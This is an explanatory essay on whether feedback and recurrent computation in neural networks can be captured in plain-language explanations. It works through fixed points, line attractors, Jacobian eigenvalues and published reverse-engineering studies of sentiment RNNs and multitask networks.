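# Can words explain feedback and repeated computation inside neural networks?

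## What is a feedback computation, and what would an explanation of one in words have to do?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program's outputs are good enough. The simplest kind is the feed-forward network. Its input is a list of numbers. The first layer turns that list into another, the next layer turns the result into a third, and so on to the output. Each layer has its own weights and acts once, and nothing from a later layer returns to an earlier one. An activation is the list of numbers at any one place in the network while it processes an input.

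In a feedback computation, part of what the system produces becomes part of what it works on next. In symbols,

h(t+1) = F(h(t), x(t)).

Here h(t) is the hidden state, the list of numbers that the network carries from one step to the next; x(t) is the input at step t; and F is the update rule, which computes the next hidden state from the other two. F stays the same at every step, so the same weights act repeatedly on a state they helped shape, and the effect of a small feature of F can become very large or die away within a few steps.

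Feedback is a hard case for explaining a network in words. A verbal explanation here means an account in ordinary prose that lets a reader predict the network's behaviour without running the equations. People often explain simple feedback devices this way. For example, a thermostat turns the heating on when the room is colder than the dial setting and off when it is warm enough. It is much less clear whether anyone can do the same for a network with thousands of interacting numbers.

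### Where networks repeat themselves

The oldest case is the recurrent neural network (RNN), which applies the same update rule at each item of a sequence. An RNN that processes a film review takes in one word at a time and updates its hidden state after each. An early word can affect a later step only through the hidden state. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, write the update in the form above, computing the next state from the previous state and the current input.

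A looped language model repeats over depth instead. Language models produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and nearly all of them are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of different layers. A looped model uses some of its layers more than once. *One Model to Loop Them All* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which an input block runs once, a recurrent block refines the hidden state some number of times, and an output block turns the final state into a prediction. The text doesn't change during the loops. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) reports that several groups have released such models with 1 to 3.5 billion weights, and that what happens to the hidden state during the loops is largely unexplored.

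Every language model that generates text has a feedback loop, whether or not its architecture is looped. The model picks a token, adds it to the text, and processes the longer text to pick the next one. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, points out that this makes ordinary generation a form of feedback. The state of this loop is text, which anyone can read, and the update rule is the entire network.

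### Where repeated updating leads

The vocabulary for describing such systems comes from the mathematics of dynamical systems, and small sums are enough to introduce it.

Under the rule "halve the number and add 3", 10 becomes 8, then 7, then 6.5, and the values approach 6. The number 6 is a fixed point, a state that the update rule leaves unchanged, because half of 6 plus 3 is 6. It is also an attractor, a state (or set of states) that nearby states move towards under repeated updating. Not every fixed point is an attractor. The rule "double the number and subtract 6" also has a fixed point at 6, but 6.1 becomes 6.2, then 6.4, then 6.8, and the distance from 6 keeps doubling.

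Attractors of this kind can serve as memory. Smith and colleagues trained a network with a hidden state of 100 numbers to store the latest signal, plus or minus, on each of three channels. They found eight fixed points, as many as there are combinations of three such signals. (These were only marginally stable, so disturbances along some directions faded very slowly.)

A network with eight separate fixed points can store any one of eight messages, but to store a quantity that varies smoothly it needs a line attractor, a continuous row of fixed or nearly fixed points. Suppose the state is a pair of numbers, and the rule keeps the first and halves the second. Starting from (3, 8), the state moves to (3, 4), (3, 2) and (3, 1), and approaches (3, 0). Starting from (5, 8), it approaches (5, 0). Every state approaches the row of points whose second number is 0, and its position along that row preserves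 the first number. *Dissipative Deep Neural Dynamical Systems* (2020) connects line attractors with the control of eye position and with integrators, which keep a running total. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) found one in RNNs trained to judge whether a review is favourable.

A system can also settle into a limit cycle, a closed path of states that it keeps repeating. Walking is the stock example from biology. *State-Denoised Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) treats a fixed point as a cycle of length one. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025), Wang, Li and colleagues had eight language models paraphrase English sentences, then paraphrase the paraphrases, for fifteen rounds. The wording mostly alternated between two versions. In a sentence about the American filibuster, GPT-4o-mini went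 from "safeguard to prevent" to "protection to stop" and back again. On a scale where 1 means that each text exactly repeats the one two rounds earlier, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.83 and Llama-3-70B 0.60, so the cycle is approximate. It persisted when the experimenters switched prompts at random or rotated the work among four models.

Some systems stay within bounds but never settle. In a chaotic system, even a tiny difference between two starting states grows until the two histories are unrelated. Jones produced chaos in released language models by feeding back the average of all the token vectors, weighted by the model's probabilities, instead of one chosen token. The prompt stayed fixed and the context did not grow, so this system differs from both ordinary generation and a looped model. Across fifteen models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the loop either fell into repeating text or became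 chaotic, depending on the sampling temperature (how strongly sampling is weighted towards the most likely tokens) and on a constant vector that Jones added to the activations. Changing only how the computer batched the runs, which affects nothing except rounding, changed the text of 173 of 192 chaotic runs in the smallest model and 7 of 192 periodic ones.

### One sentence, three behaviours

The control loop is the kind of feedback people find easiest to talk about. It has a target, an error (the measured distance from the target) and a correction that depends on the error. Freeman and Chen (2023), in *General solutions to first-order DT system, stability and convergence*, use the example of a 3D printer's heater. At every step, the controller compares the measured temperature with the desired one and sets the heat in proportion to the difference. Many feedback systems have none of these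 parts. An RNN's state is fed back to it as input, but nobody has given it a target for that state, so calling its activity "correction" is a hypothesis about what training produced.

Now let a system move a fraction k of the way to its target at each step. Engineers call k the gain. If the error is e, the system moves by k·e, and what remains is e − k·e, or (1 − k)·e. Each step thus multiplies the error by (1 − k), and after n steps the original error has met that factor n times. From an error of 8:

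| Gain k | Multiplier 1 − k | Error at successive steps | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 8, 4, 2, 1 | settles |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 8, −4, 2, −1 | settles while swinging from side to side |
| 2.5 | −1.5 | 8, −12, 18, −27 | diverges |

The description "each step corrects towards the target" is true of every row. With a gain of 2.5, each step still moves the system in the right direction, but it overshoots and ends up further from the target than before. Someone who knew only that description would expect all three systems to reach the target, but the last one does not. Adding that the system has a fixed point at its target does not help, because that is also true of every row.

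Words can describe this loop if they give the size of each correction as well as its direction. The vague sentence gave only the direction, and in a loop the size determines the outcome. "Each step halves the error" is one word shorter, and from it a reader can work out that an error of 8 falls below 0.01 in ten steps. A gain of 1.5 also halves the size of the error but flips its sign, so the sentence must also say that the sign flips. For a gain of 2.5, one could write that each step overshoots and leaves an error half as large again in the opposite direction. The remaining questions are what a sentence about a feedback system must contain, and whether a short sentence with that content exists for a real network.

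Feeding a language model's output back to it as input produces similar outcomes. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) recounts that earlier studies sorted these runs into those that contract, oscillate or wander outwards. Repeated paraphrasing may draw texts together in meaning, while repeated negation may scatter them. "The model rewrites its last output" is true in both cases, so a reader can't use it to predict which outcome will occur.

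### From one number to many

The multiplier (1 − k) is how much a small change in the present error changes the next one. Freeman and Chen explain that the error shrinks toward zero if the multiplier's size is below 1, grows if its size is above 1, and changes sign at every step if the multiplier is negative. The system is therefore stable when k is between 0 and 2. When k is exactly 1, the error reaches zero in a single step, and when k is exactly 2, it alternates between 8 and −8 forever.

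Most update rules are curved, so the multiplier differs from place to place. For example, the rule "square the number" has fixed points at 0 and 1. Near 1 it roughly doubles any small deviation, so 1.1 goes to 1.21 and then to 1.46, while near 0 it shrinks deviations almost to nothing. The rule therefore has an attractor at 0 and a repelling point at 1, and a single multiplier can't describe both.

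When the state is a list of numbers, the multiplier is replaced by a matrix called the Jacobian. Its entries give how much a small change in each number of the present state changes each number of the next. Its eigenvalues play the role that (1 − k) played above. They are the multipliers along the matrix's special directions, and some come in pairs that combine stretching with rotation. MIT's lecture slides *Evalues and Nat Freqs* (2025) give the rule that a linear system is stable if every eigenvalue has size below 1. The two-number line attractor above has an eigenvalue of 1 along the row, where the system preserves differences, and 0.5 across it, where differences fade.

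MIT's *Crane Control and Root Loci* (2026) analyses a feedback system with both a matrix and words. A crane on a track measures its distance to a beacon a hundred times a second, and the controller sets the crane's acceleration in proportion to that distance. The state is two numbers, distance and speed. With gain K, the matrix's eigenvalues are 1 ± 0.01√K·i, where i is the square root of −1. Their size is the square root of 1 + 0.0001·K, which is above 1 for every positive K, so no choice of gain will make this crane settle. The course notes explain that when the crane reaches the beacon, its acceleration is zero but its speed is not, so it rolls past. This verbal explanation is good enough to suggest a repair, an extra term that brakes the crane when the error is changing fast. With suitable gains, this brings all the eigenvalues below 1 in size. But we need the eigenvalues to tell whether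 the uncorrected crane's swings stay the same size or grow. At K = 100 their size is 1.005, so at a hundred steps a second the swings grow by about 64 per cent every second.

### What to ask of an explanation in words

People who say that they have explained a network's activity in words may have done quite different things.

They may have given a state description, which says what one activation represents at one moment. For the system with gain k, an example is "this number is the distance still to go". *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) notes that most explanations of single units inside networks say which inputs make the unit strongly active, and these are state descriptions. A state description can be completely correct without explaining the feedback, because "the distance still to go" is right for all three gains.

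A rule description specifies how each state turns into the next, for example "each step halves the error." It depends on state descriptions to define its terms, since nobody can apply that rule without knowing which number is the error.

An explanation may also describe just one particular run, such as one where the error was 8, then 4, then 2. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that a full trace like this is always available, for any network and any input, and even amounts to a formal proof that this input leads to this output. But it is rarely a good explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating, and it covers only that one input.

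Plausibility is a poor guide to whether an explanation is good. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a case in which two research groups analysed the same task and produced explanations of the same model that both looked valid but contradicted each other. A good explanation mainly has to meet three demands, and it can meet any two while failing the third.

An explanation should predict behaviour that its author had not seen. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish between accuracy, which is how well an explanation fits the data it was based on, and fruitfulness, which is how well it predicts new data. They also value precision, meaning that an explanation rules out most of what could have happened. "Each step corrects towards the target" is accurate but very imprecise. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) turns the demand for prediction into a test. It gives language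 models the weights of a small network that predicts deaths after a type of brain haemorrhage, and asks them to explain what the network computes and write a simple model that behaves the same way. The experimenters then compare that model's predictions with the network's.

For a feedback system, the comparison has to cover many steps because small errors in a description compound. "The network roughly keeps the stored value" fits a multiplier of 0.98 and one of 1.02 equally well, but after a hundred steps the first leaves 13 per cent of the value and the second makes it seven times as large. This is a difficulty with line attractors, where the multiplier that matters is close to 1. Smith and colleagues had a similar problem with equations. They replaced an ordinary trained RNN with straight-line approximations around its fixed points and ran these forward, but the errors built up until the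 path diverged, so they had to predict one step at a time instead. Even with an exact description, we can't predict the distant future of a chaotic system, but we can still predict other things about it. Jones, for example, forecast how many steps the loop would linger near the remains of a vanished cycle, and came within one pass of the measured time in 42 of 48 cases.

The explanation should also predict what happens when someone changes the network's state. *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) calls an interpretation faithful when it tracks the network under such interventions. This matters because a feedback system and a fixed routine can produce identical outputs. Suppose two devices both produce the errors 8, 4, 2, 1. One measures its error at each step and halves it. The other stores the starting error and divides it by two once for each step it counts, without measuring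 anything. If someone changes the third error from 2 to 6 in both devices, the measuring device goes to 3 and the counting device goes to 1. "Each step halves the error" is therefore false of the counting device, even though it describes every undisturbed run of both.

Finally, the account should be much shorter than the weights. Otherwise the question would be trivial, since reading the equations and weights aloud would count as an explanation in words. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) likewise requires an explanation to be compact and to help predict what a system will do in new circumstances. Ayonrinde and Jaburi measure an explanation's length relative to background theory, meaning what the reader already knows. For example, "It has a line attractor" works as a short explanation only for someone who has learned the term.

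A description in words can be much shorter than a list of a network's weights. The network that stored three signals, a type called a GRU, has 100 numbers in its state and 30,000 weights in its recurrent connections alone. Nineteen words can describe what it does: "It has eight resting states, one for each combination, and a new signal moves it to the matching one." Such a description works if the network behaves in much the same way across the region where its states actually fall. If it behaves differently in every neighbourhood, the description needs a clause for each. Smith and colleagues note a similar problem in the mathematical version of this exercise, where adding more local pieces can improve the fit but makes the result harder to interpret.

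## How do researchers work out what a recurrent network is doing?

Researchers usually check whether a recurrent network behaves simply in the region its states visit by searching that region for fixed points, which are states that the network's update rule leaves unchanged. They then study how the network behaves near those points. Sussillo and Barak (2012) developed this method on small trained networks in *Opening the Black Box*. They reasoned that a nonlinear update rule is very hard to understand as a whole, but that close to a fixed point it acts almost like multiplication by a matrix, which is easy to analyse.

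### Finding where the state stands still

Researchers begin by running the trained network on ordinary inputs and recording its hidden states, so that the search stays in territory the network uses. They then hold the input x constant, usually at zero, and measure how far a single update would move any given state h:

q(h) = (1/N) ‖h − F(h, x)‖²

N is the number of units (the individual numbers that make up the hidden state), and the double bars stand for length, so q is the average squared change per unit. It is zero at a fixed point and nowhere else. (Sussillo and Barak's networks ran in continuous time, so they used half the squared speed, which serves the same purpose.)

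Next, a computer repeatedly adjusts the numbers in one of the recorded states to make q smaller. Training a network involves the same kind of search, except that here the weights stay fixed and the state changes. Each search finds at most one point, so researchers repeat it from hundreds or thousands of starting states and keep the end points where q is tiny.

Letting the network run until it settles would be easier, but this finds only attractors. Under the rule "square the number", for example, 0.9 becomes 0.81, then 0.66, and approaches the attractor at 0. Minimising q from 0.9 leads instead to the repelling point at 1.

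Fixed points that repel a network's state can also matter to its computation. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units on the three-channel memory task that Smith and colleagues later adapted. Searches from 600 starting states found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of signals. Sixteen were saddles that attract the state along every direction but one and repel it along that one. The last two repelled the state along four directions and had no obvious use. To test whether the saddles played a role, Sussillo and Barak took one switch between memories and gradually raised the strength of the input pulse from 0 to 1. As the pulse grew stronger, the state passed closer to a saddle and then crossed over to the new memory. A description of only the eight attractors is therefore enough to predict the effect of a full-strength pulse, but not how weak a pulse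 can be before it has no lasting effect.

The search also finds slow points, where q is small but not zero. Another network, with 100 units, had to output the average of the last two pulses, so it needed to store two graded numbers. The trained network stored them on a sheet of slow points with only two true fixed points, rather than on a flat sheet made entirely of fixed points. Over 1,000 simulated seconds the state drifted along the sheet, but a normal trial took about 30 seconds, too short for the drift to matter. As Sussillo and Barak point out, most tasks don't require perfect memory, so training doesn't favor it.

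### Reading the neighbourhood of a fixed point

At each point that they keep, researchers compute two Jacobians. The recurrent Jacobian, J_rec, is the one already described, and the input Jacobian, J_inp, gives the effect of a small input on the next state. If Δh is the state's displacement from the fixed point, then nearby

Δh(t+1) ≈ J_rec Δh(t) + J_inp x(t).

The eigenvalues of J_rec show how long the network retains information. A disturbance along a direction with eigenvalue λ falls to about 37 per cent of its size in |1/ln|λ|| steps, which is about 100 steps when λ is 0.99 and fewer than two when λ is 0.5. In a network with hundreds of units, most eigenvalues are usually well below 1 in size, and the few close to 1 indicate what the network can store.

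Each eigenvalue also comes with two eigenvectors. The right eigenvector is the direction in which the state moves when the network stores something. The left eigenvector determines how much of an input the network stores, and the two can point in quite different directions.

The linear approximation sometimes works surprisingly far from the fixed point. Sussillo and Barak trained a 200-unit network to produce a sine wave at any of 51 frequencies, chosen by a constant input. For each frequency, the state travelled around a loop with a fixed point in the middle, and two unstable directions at that point made the state spiral outwards. The rotation speed calculated at the fixed point closely matched the required frequency in all 51 cases. They all fit the sentence "The state circles a point that repels it, at a speed set by the input." A reader who has the eigenvalues can use this description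 to predict the wave's frequency, but not its height. Under the linear approximation the circles would grow forever, because it leaves out the curvature that holds them at a steady size.

### What the mathematics guarantees

The Hartman–Grobman theorem provides the theoretical support for this method. Smith and colleagues summarise it as saying that a nonlinear system behaves qualitatively like its linear approximation near a hyperbolic fixed point. For a network that updates in steps, a fixed point is hyperbolic if no eigenvalue of the linear approximation has a magnitude of exactly 1. If the approximation has an attractor or a saddle at such a point, so does the network.

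The theorem doesn't specify how large "near" is, so the guarantee may cover only a tiny patch around the point. It also doesn't specify how closely the numbers will agree, and it doesn't apply when an eigenvalue has size 1. For example, the rules "h becomes h − h³" and "h becomes h + h³" both have a fixed point at 0 with a multiplier of exactly 1, so they have the same linear approximation, in which the state stays where it is. But starting from 0.1, the first rule moves the state to 0.099 and then slowly towards 0, while the second moves it to 0.101 and then slowly further away.

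The theorem does not cover a perfect line attractor, which has an eigenvalue of exactly 1 along the line. It is therefore least helpful for networks that store graded quantities, which are among the method's best-known successes. Smith and colleagues acknowledge the gap and report that it has not caused major trouble in practice. The theorem also does not cover slow points, because they are not fixed points. For these, Sussillo and Barak rely on the linear term outweighing both the leftover motion and the curvature, a condition that anyone can check numerically.

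No theorem shows that a network uses the fixed points that a search finds, so researchers need to test this in each new application. In the three-channel network, they did so by gradually strengthening the pulse.

### A running score for reviews

*Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, the best-known application to language, trained four kinds of RNN to decide whether a text was favourable. One was the plain ("vanilla") kind. The other three, the LSTM, the GRU and the Update Gate RNN, have learned gates that control how much of the old state is kept at each update. The texts were 50,000 film reviews from IMDB, 500,000 user reviews from Yelp, and 11,855 sentences from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank.

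The activity of single units in an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews looked inscrutable, but two or three directions accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in the hidden state as a whole. When researchers started the network in a random state from its normal range and gave it no input, the state almost stopped changing within a few steps. They found about 500 approximate fixed points, which lay along a single curve. The curve ran in the direction that the network's output layer uses to classify a review as favourable or unfavourable.

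Along the curve, the slowest-fading direction had a time constant of roughly 1,000 words, and the next two had time constants of roughly 100. A Yelp review averages about 175 words, so 84 per cent of the first word's push along the slowest direction remains at the end of an average review, compared with only 17 per cent along the next two.

Words move the state along this line. The researchers multiplied each word's input vector by the input Jacobian to find how the word pushes the state, then used the left eigenvector to find how much of that push the network would retain. "Great" and "amazing" gave pushes in one direction, "bad" and "horrible" in the other, and neutral words gave almost none. The right eigenvector lay along the curve of fixed points, so each retained push moved the state to a nearby fixed point, where it stayed until the next positive or negative word. After k steps, a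 word's contribution is its retained push multiplied by λᵏ. Because λ is close to 1, the contribution depends little on when the word appeared.

The best short summary is that the network keeps a running score. Each favourable word raises the score, each unfavourable word lowers it, and the final score determines the verdict. A reader can predict from this that a review with more praise than complaint will be classed as favourable, that adding neutral words will change little, and that shuffling the words will change nothing.

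When the linear approximation around the nearest fixed point was used to predict one step ahead, its error was about 10 per cent of the state's length. The errors accumulated over many steps, and a classifier built from the approximation was much less accurate than the LSTM. The summary in words is still in some ways more dependable than the equations it came from. A linear model trained from scratch was only about 3 per cent worse than the LSTM, so adding up contributions is nearly sufficient for the task.

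The bag-of-words model, which gives every word a weight and adds up the weights, was an existing program that did nearly what the summary describes. On Yelp it was right 93.37 per cent of the time, against 95.05 for the LSTM and 95.84 for the GRU. On IMDB it beat all four networks. The same line attractor appeared in nearly every combination of network and dataset, though a vanilla RNN trained on Yelp reached a different solution with an unstable oscillation. The two-point gap on Yelp suggested that the gated networks were also using word order, and the researchers guessed that this involved phrases such as "not bad".

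### "Not bad" and "extremely good"

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, looked for contextual processing in the GRU. Shuffling the words of each Yelp review lowered the network's accuracy by about 4 percentage points, contradicting the prediction that word order is irrelevant.

They first built a toy language in which they knew the right answer. Its ordinary words were worth −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. One special word doubled the value of the next word, and another reversed the sign of the next four. Once again, RNNs trained to keep the total developed a line attractor. The special words pushed the state sideways off the line rather than along it, into a region where the same word has a different effect. The state stayed off the line while the special word applied, which was one step for the doubler and four for the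 reverser.

To find English words that change how the network responds to later words, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo took the 10,000 most common words in the Yelp data and measured how much each one altered the input Jacobian, which describes the network's response to the next word. "Not", "never", "very" and "definitely" scored high, as expected, but so did "zero", "two" and "poisoning". A single plane accounted for 96.2 per cent of the variation in the state's sideways displacements from the line, with negators in one part of the plane and intensifiers in another. After "not" or "extremely", the state returned to the line over five to ten words.

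In symbols, the input Jacobian at a displaced state h is approximately its value at the nearby point h* on the line, plus a few corrections:

J_inp(h) ≈ J_inp(h*) + Σₚ [(h − h*) · mₚ] Aₚ.

Each mₚ is a direction off the line, and the bracket measures how far the state has moved in that direction. Aₚ is a fixed table that gives the resulting change in the effect of every word. One correction captures 83 per cent of the variation across modifier words, two capture 96 per cent and three capture 98 per cent. As the state returns to the line, the brackets shrink to zero and the modifier's effect fades.

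An intervention supports this account. When the experimenters removed the sideways part of the state at every step, the network still added up good and bad words but no longer responded to "not" or "extremely", and its accuracy fell about as far as it had under shuffling. Removing random directions had almost no effect.

They also found two smaller effects. The network's starting state for each review lies off the line, on the intensifiers' side, so the opening words count for more. The closing words also count for more, because a word's push is strongest at first and fades to its lasting value over about 50 words. Cancelling the opening effect lowered test accuracy by 0.17 percentage points, and cancelling the closing effect lowered it by 0.05.

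Maheswaranathan and Sussillo then added these discoveries to the bag-of-words model one at a time.

| Model | Yelp accuracy (%) | IMDB accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.57 | 89.47 |
| … plus opening and closing effects | 94.37 | 89.60 |
| … plus modifier words instead | 95.40 | 90.68 |
| … plus both | 95.63 | 90.75 |
| GRU | 95.84 | 89.63 |
| LSTM | 95.05 | 91.59 |

On Yelp, the full model closes about 90 per cent of the gap between bag-of-words and the GRU. The summary now needs a longer second sentence: "The network keeps a running score. Each word adds its own amount, words like 'not' and 'very' change how much the next several words add, and the opening and closing words count extra."

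That summary is still short, but the table is weaker evidence about the GRU than it looks, because the accuracies compare each model with the correct labels and not with the other model's answers. Two classifiers that are right on 95.63 and 95.84 per cent of reviews could disagree on as many as 8.5 per cent of them. The summary also leaves out the weights, and even the simplest bag-of-words model has one for each of the 90,000 words in the network's vocabulary. Readers who know English can guess rough weights for "awful" and "delicious", which is a large part of why the summary can be so brief, but they would not guess from it that "poisoning" changes how the network treats the following word.

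### Choosing which signal to count

In the review networks, a word such as "not" changes the effect of the words just after it. Other tasks require a network to ignore a whole stream of input for as long as an instruction lasts. Mante, Sussillo and colleagues studied such a task in two macaque monkeys in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (2013). The monkeys watched dots that drifted mostly one way and were mostly one colour. A cue indicated whether to judge the motion or the colour, and the monkeys answered with an eye movement.

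In recordings from 388 single units and 1,014 groups of neurons in and around the frontal eye field, the motion signal arrived at close to full strength even when the monkey was judging colour, but it had little effect on the choice. This did not fit the obvious explanation that the brain filters out the irrelevant signal before it reaches the area that decides. So Mante and colleagues trained an RNN on a similar task, with both signals always entering at full strength, and analysed the network with the fixed-point method.

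They found two line attractors, one for each instruction, which never exist at the same time. Movement along the line accumulates evidence, as in the review networks. Surprisingly, the network ignores irrelevant evidence even though a pulse of it pushes the state along the line about as far as a relevant pulse would. The irrelevant pulse also pushes the state off the line, and as the state returns, it moves back along the line to where it was before the pulse.

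A system with two numbers can do the same. Its state is (a, b), where a is the running total and b is a temporary displacement. At each step, b halves and a changes by c times b's previous value. The instruction sets c to 0.5 for "judge motion" and −0.5 for "judge colour". A pulse of motion adds (1, 1) to the state, and a pulse of colour adds (1, −1).

| Instruction | Pulse | Running total a, step by step | Final total |
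|---|---|---|---|
| Judge motion (c = 0.5) | motion | 1, 1.5, 1.75, … | 2 |
| Judge motion (c = 0.5) | colour | 1, 0.5, 0.25, … | 0 |
| Judge colour (c = −0.5) | motion | 1, 0.5, 0.25, … | 0 |
| Judge colour (c = −0.5) | colour | 1, 1.5, 1.75, … | 2 |

Every pulse first raises the total by 1, and the steps that follow either double that gain or cancel it. The eigenvalues are 1 and 0.5 under both instructions, so we can't tell from them which signal counts. The right eigenvector for the stored total is also the same under both, but its left eigenvector changes from (1, 1) for motion to (1, −1) for colour. Multiplying this left eigenvector by a pulse, entry by entry, and adding the results gives the final total. Mante and colleagues call it the selection vector. In their network, it pointed strongly towards the relevant signal and at right angles to the irrelevant one, along the whole of each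 line.

Both signals push the running total, but the instruction changes how the network settles afterwards, so that only the relevant push lasts. A reader can predict from this description that a brief irrelevant pulse will show up in the network's activity and then vanish from the total, and simulated pulses did that. Smith and colleagues later found the same arrangement in their own 128-unit network.

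"Running total" is the less certain part of the sentence. Mante and colleagues also trained a network on only strong, noise-free signals, which it did not need to accumulate. It developed a saddle point instead of a line attractor, and a small push sent its state quickly to one choice or the other. The state of a third network, trained to decide under time pressure, drifted towards a single resting point. The selection vector worked in the same way in all three. Whether a network developed a line attractor thus depended on its training data, and someone who knew only the task could not have told which kind of network they had.

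It is uncertain whether monkeys' brains use this mechanism. The sensory signals persisted in the network but faded in the recordings before the end of the viewing period, and one monkey's colour results were ambiguous. *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics* (Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani, 2024) fitted linear models to prefrontal recordings and found two mechanisms that performed equally well. The instruction changed the recurrent dynamics in one and subtly altered the inputs in the other. This ambiguity is easier to resolve in an artificial network, because researchers can read its weights and set its state to any value.

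### Parts that several tasks share

Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, trained single networks on 15 tasks and found that much of the machinery served several tasks. A network that does many things may therefore not need a separate explanation for each. They call these recurring patterns "dynamical motifs". A motif might be a set of attractors or a boundary between two decisions, together with the movement around it.

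In one task, the network receives a direction, waits, and then has to point the same way, or the opposite way in the "anti" version. During the wait, the network's state stays on a ring attractor, a line attractor bent into a closed loop so that each position can stand for an angle. Both versions use the same ring. When the signal to respond arrives, the ring tilts in the space of possible states, and only then can the output layer read the state's position on it. Tasks that need only a category, such as which half of the circle the direction lies in, use two separate attractors instead of a ring.

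Driscoll and colleagues tested whether two tasks share a structure by blending the networks' two task signals in small steps and tracking the fixed points. They counted the relevant fixed point as shared if it moved smoothly from one task to the other. For some pairs of tasks it jumped, although they caution that a different way of blending the signals might have avoided the jump.

One possible summary of the pointing tasks is that the network works out the direction it must point, stores it as a position on a ring, and, when told to respond, tilts the ring so that it affects the output. If that is right, damaging one part of the network should impair every task that uses it and spare the rest. When Driscoll and colleagues silenced a cluster of units active in delayed responses, performance fell only on tasks with a delayed response, and the ring no longer tilted properly.

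If the summary is right, a network that already has the parts of a task should need very little training to combine them. Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on one task that supplied the reversal and another that supplied the ring. They then froze all the existing weights and trained only a new task signal, one number for each of the 256 units. These networks learned the "anti" memory task about as well as networks first trained on all 14 other tasks. Networks whose earlier tasks did not include a reversal learned slowly and unreliably. Tasks that shared little with any other, such as judging whether two stimuli match, were also harder to add.

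The summary gives only the order of the parts and omits most of what is in the network. As one relevant fixed point moved between tasks, several to hundreds of others, belonging to other stages of other tasks, moved too. These don't interfere, because the state stays closer to the relevant ones. But a reader who learned about the ring would not know the others exist.

Networks of this kind have since become standard test cases. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* (2025) includes the 15 tasks in a collection for testing models of neural activity, and uses fixed points to track how the dynamics change between stages of a task. *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces* (Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2025) found that when monkeys switched between three related tasks, their brains reused the same patterns of neural activity to represent the information the tasks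 had in common.

Sussillo co-wrote nearly all the work on trained networks described here, so results from other groups are especially useful evidence. Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning*, trained RNNs to answer several yes-or-no questions at once about two hidden quantities, using noisy observations over 20 steps. The networks stored their current estimate of both quantities in a two-dimensional continuous attractor. Vafidis and colleagues also proved that any system that answers enough questions of this type optimally must carry such an estimate in its state. For these tasks, a researcher can therefore write a correct description of the state before examining the network. The proof doesn't show how the network updates the estimate.

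Driscoll and colleagues expect fixed points to give a poor account of tasks where the input changes continuously, a limit that applies to the whole method. In their tasks, the input stays constant during each stage, apart from noise, so each stage has its own unchanging set of fixed points. None of the 15 tasks produced a limit cycle, which networks can need for precisely timed responses. In a review, the input changes with every word, but the method worked there because one word moves the state only a short way and the state soon returns to the line.

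## When does a description in terms of stable states fail?

The simplest description a fixed-point search produces is "the network settles into state A or state B". This can be true and still leave a reader unable to predict what the network does. A better sentence sometimes solves the problem, but in other cases only numbers or a formula will.

### Networks that never settle

One example is a network with a hidden state of three numbers. At each step, the last number drops out, the other two move one place along, and the new input goes into first place. After the inputs 4, 7 and 2, the state is (2, 7, 4). If the input then stays at zero, the state reaches (0, 0, 0) in three steps.

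A search with the input held at zero would find this one attractor. All the eigenvalues there are 0, which would normally suggest that the network stores nothing, yet it keeps a perfect record of its last three inputs. It holds this record during the transient, the period before it settles. "It settles to zero" is true but useless as a description. "It stores the last three inputs in order" is just as short and describes the network completely, so better words are enough in this case.

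Stable states are harder to use when the input keeps changing, because each fixed point belongs to one constant input. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, searched for fixed points with input pulses and noisy input streams set to zero. If such inputs move the state far, unlike the words in the review networks, the fixed points found with zero input describe a situation that never occurs when the network is running.

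Words can fix this only if an input has much the same effect whatever state the network is in. *InputDSA* (Huang and Rajan, 2026) presents a method that separates a system's own dynamics from the effects of its inputs. The method helps compare systems, but its results are mathematical, so someone would still have to put them into words.

### Line attractors break easily

*Back to the Continuous Attractor* (Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two units. Each unit's activity moves towards 1 minus the other's activity, or towards 0 if that difference is negative. The network stays at rest at any pair of activities that add up to 1, such as (0.3, 0.7) or (0.8, 0.2), so it has a line attractor and can store a graded quantity.

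Now suppose each unit subtracts 0.99 times the other's activity. The difference between their activities shrinks by about 1 per cent per unit of time, and every starting pair ends at the same point, where both activities are about 0.503. If each unit subtracts 1.01 times the other's activity, the difference grows instead, and the state ends at (1, 0) or (0, 1) unless the activities start exactly equal.

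A line attractor requires an exact balance at every point along the line, and almost any small change in the weights upsets that balance somewhere. Training moves the weights in small, noisy steps, so it can get close to that balance but will not reach it exactly.

When the weight is 1.01, it is strictly correct that "the network settles into A or B". But after ten units of time, the stored difference has changed by only about a tenth, and the network is in neither state for as long as the memory is useful.

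Ságodi and colleagues argue that approximate line attractors are good enough. They use a theorem by Fenichel, who proved that if an attractor is bounded and the state returns quickly when pushed off it, a small change to the update rule leaves a nearby curve of the same shape. This curve still attracts the state, which now drifts slowly along it. If the fastest drift has speed v, then after time t the stored values have moved by at most v·t on average. Conversely, a change no larger than v can turn the slow curve back into an exact attractor.

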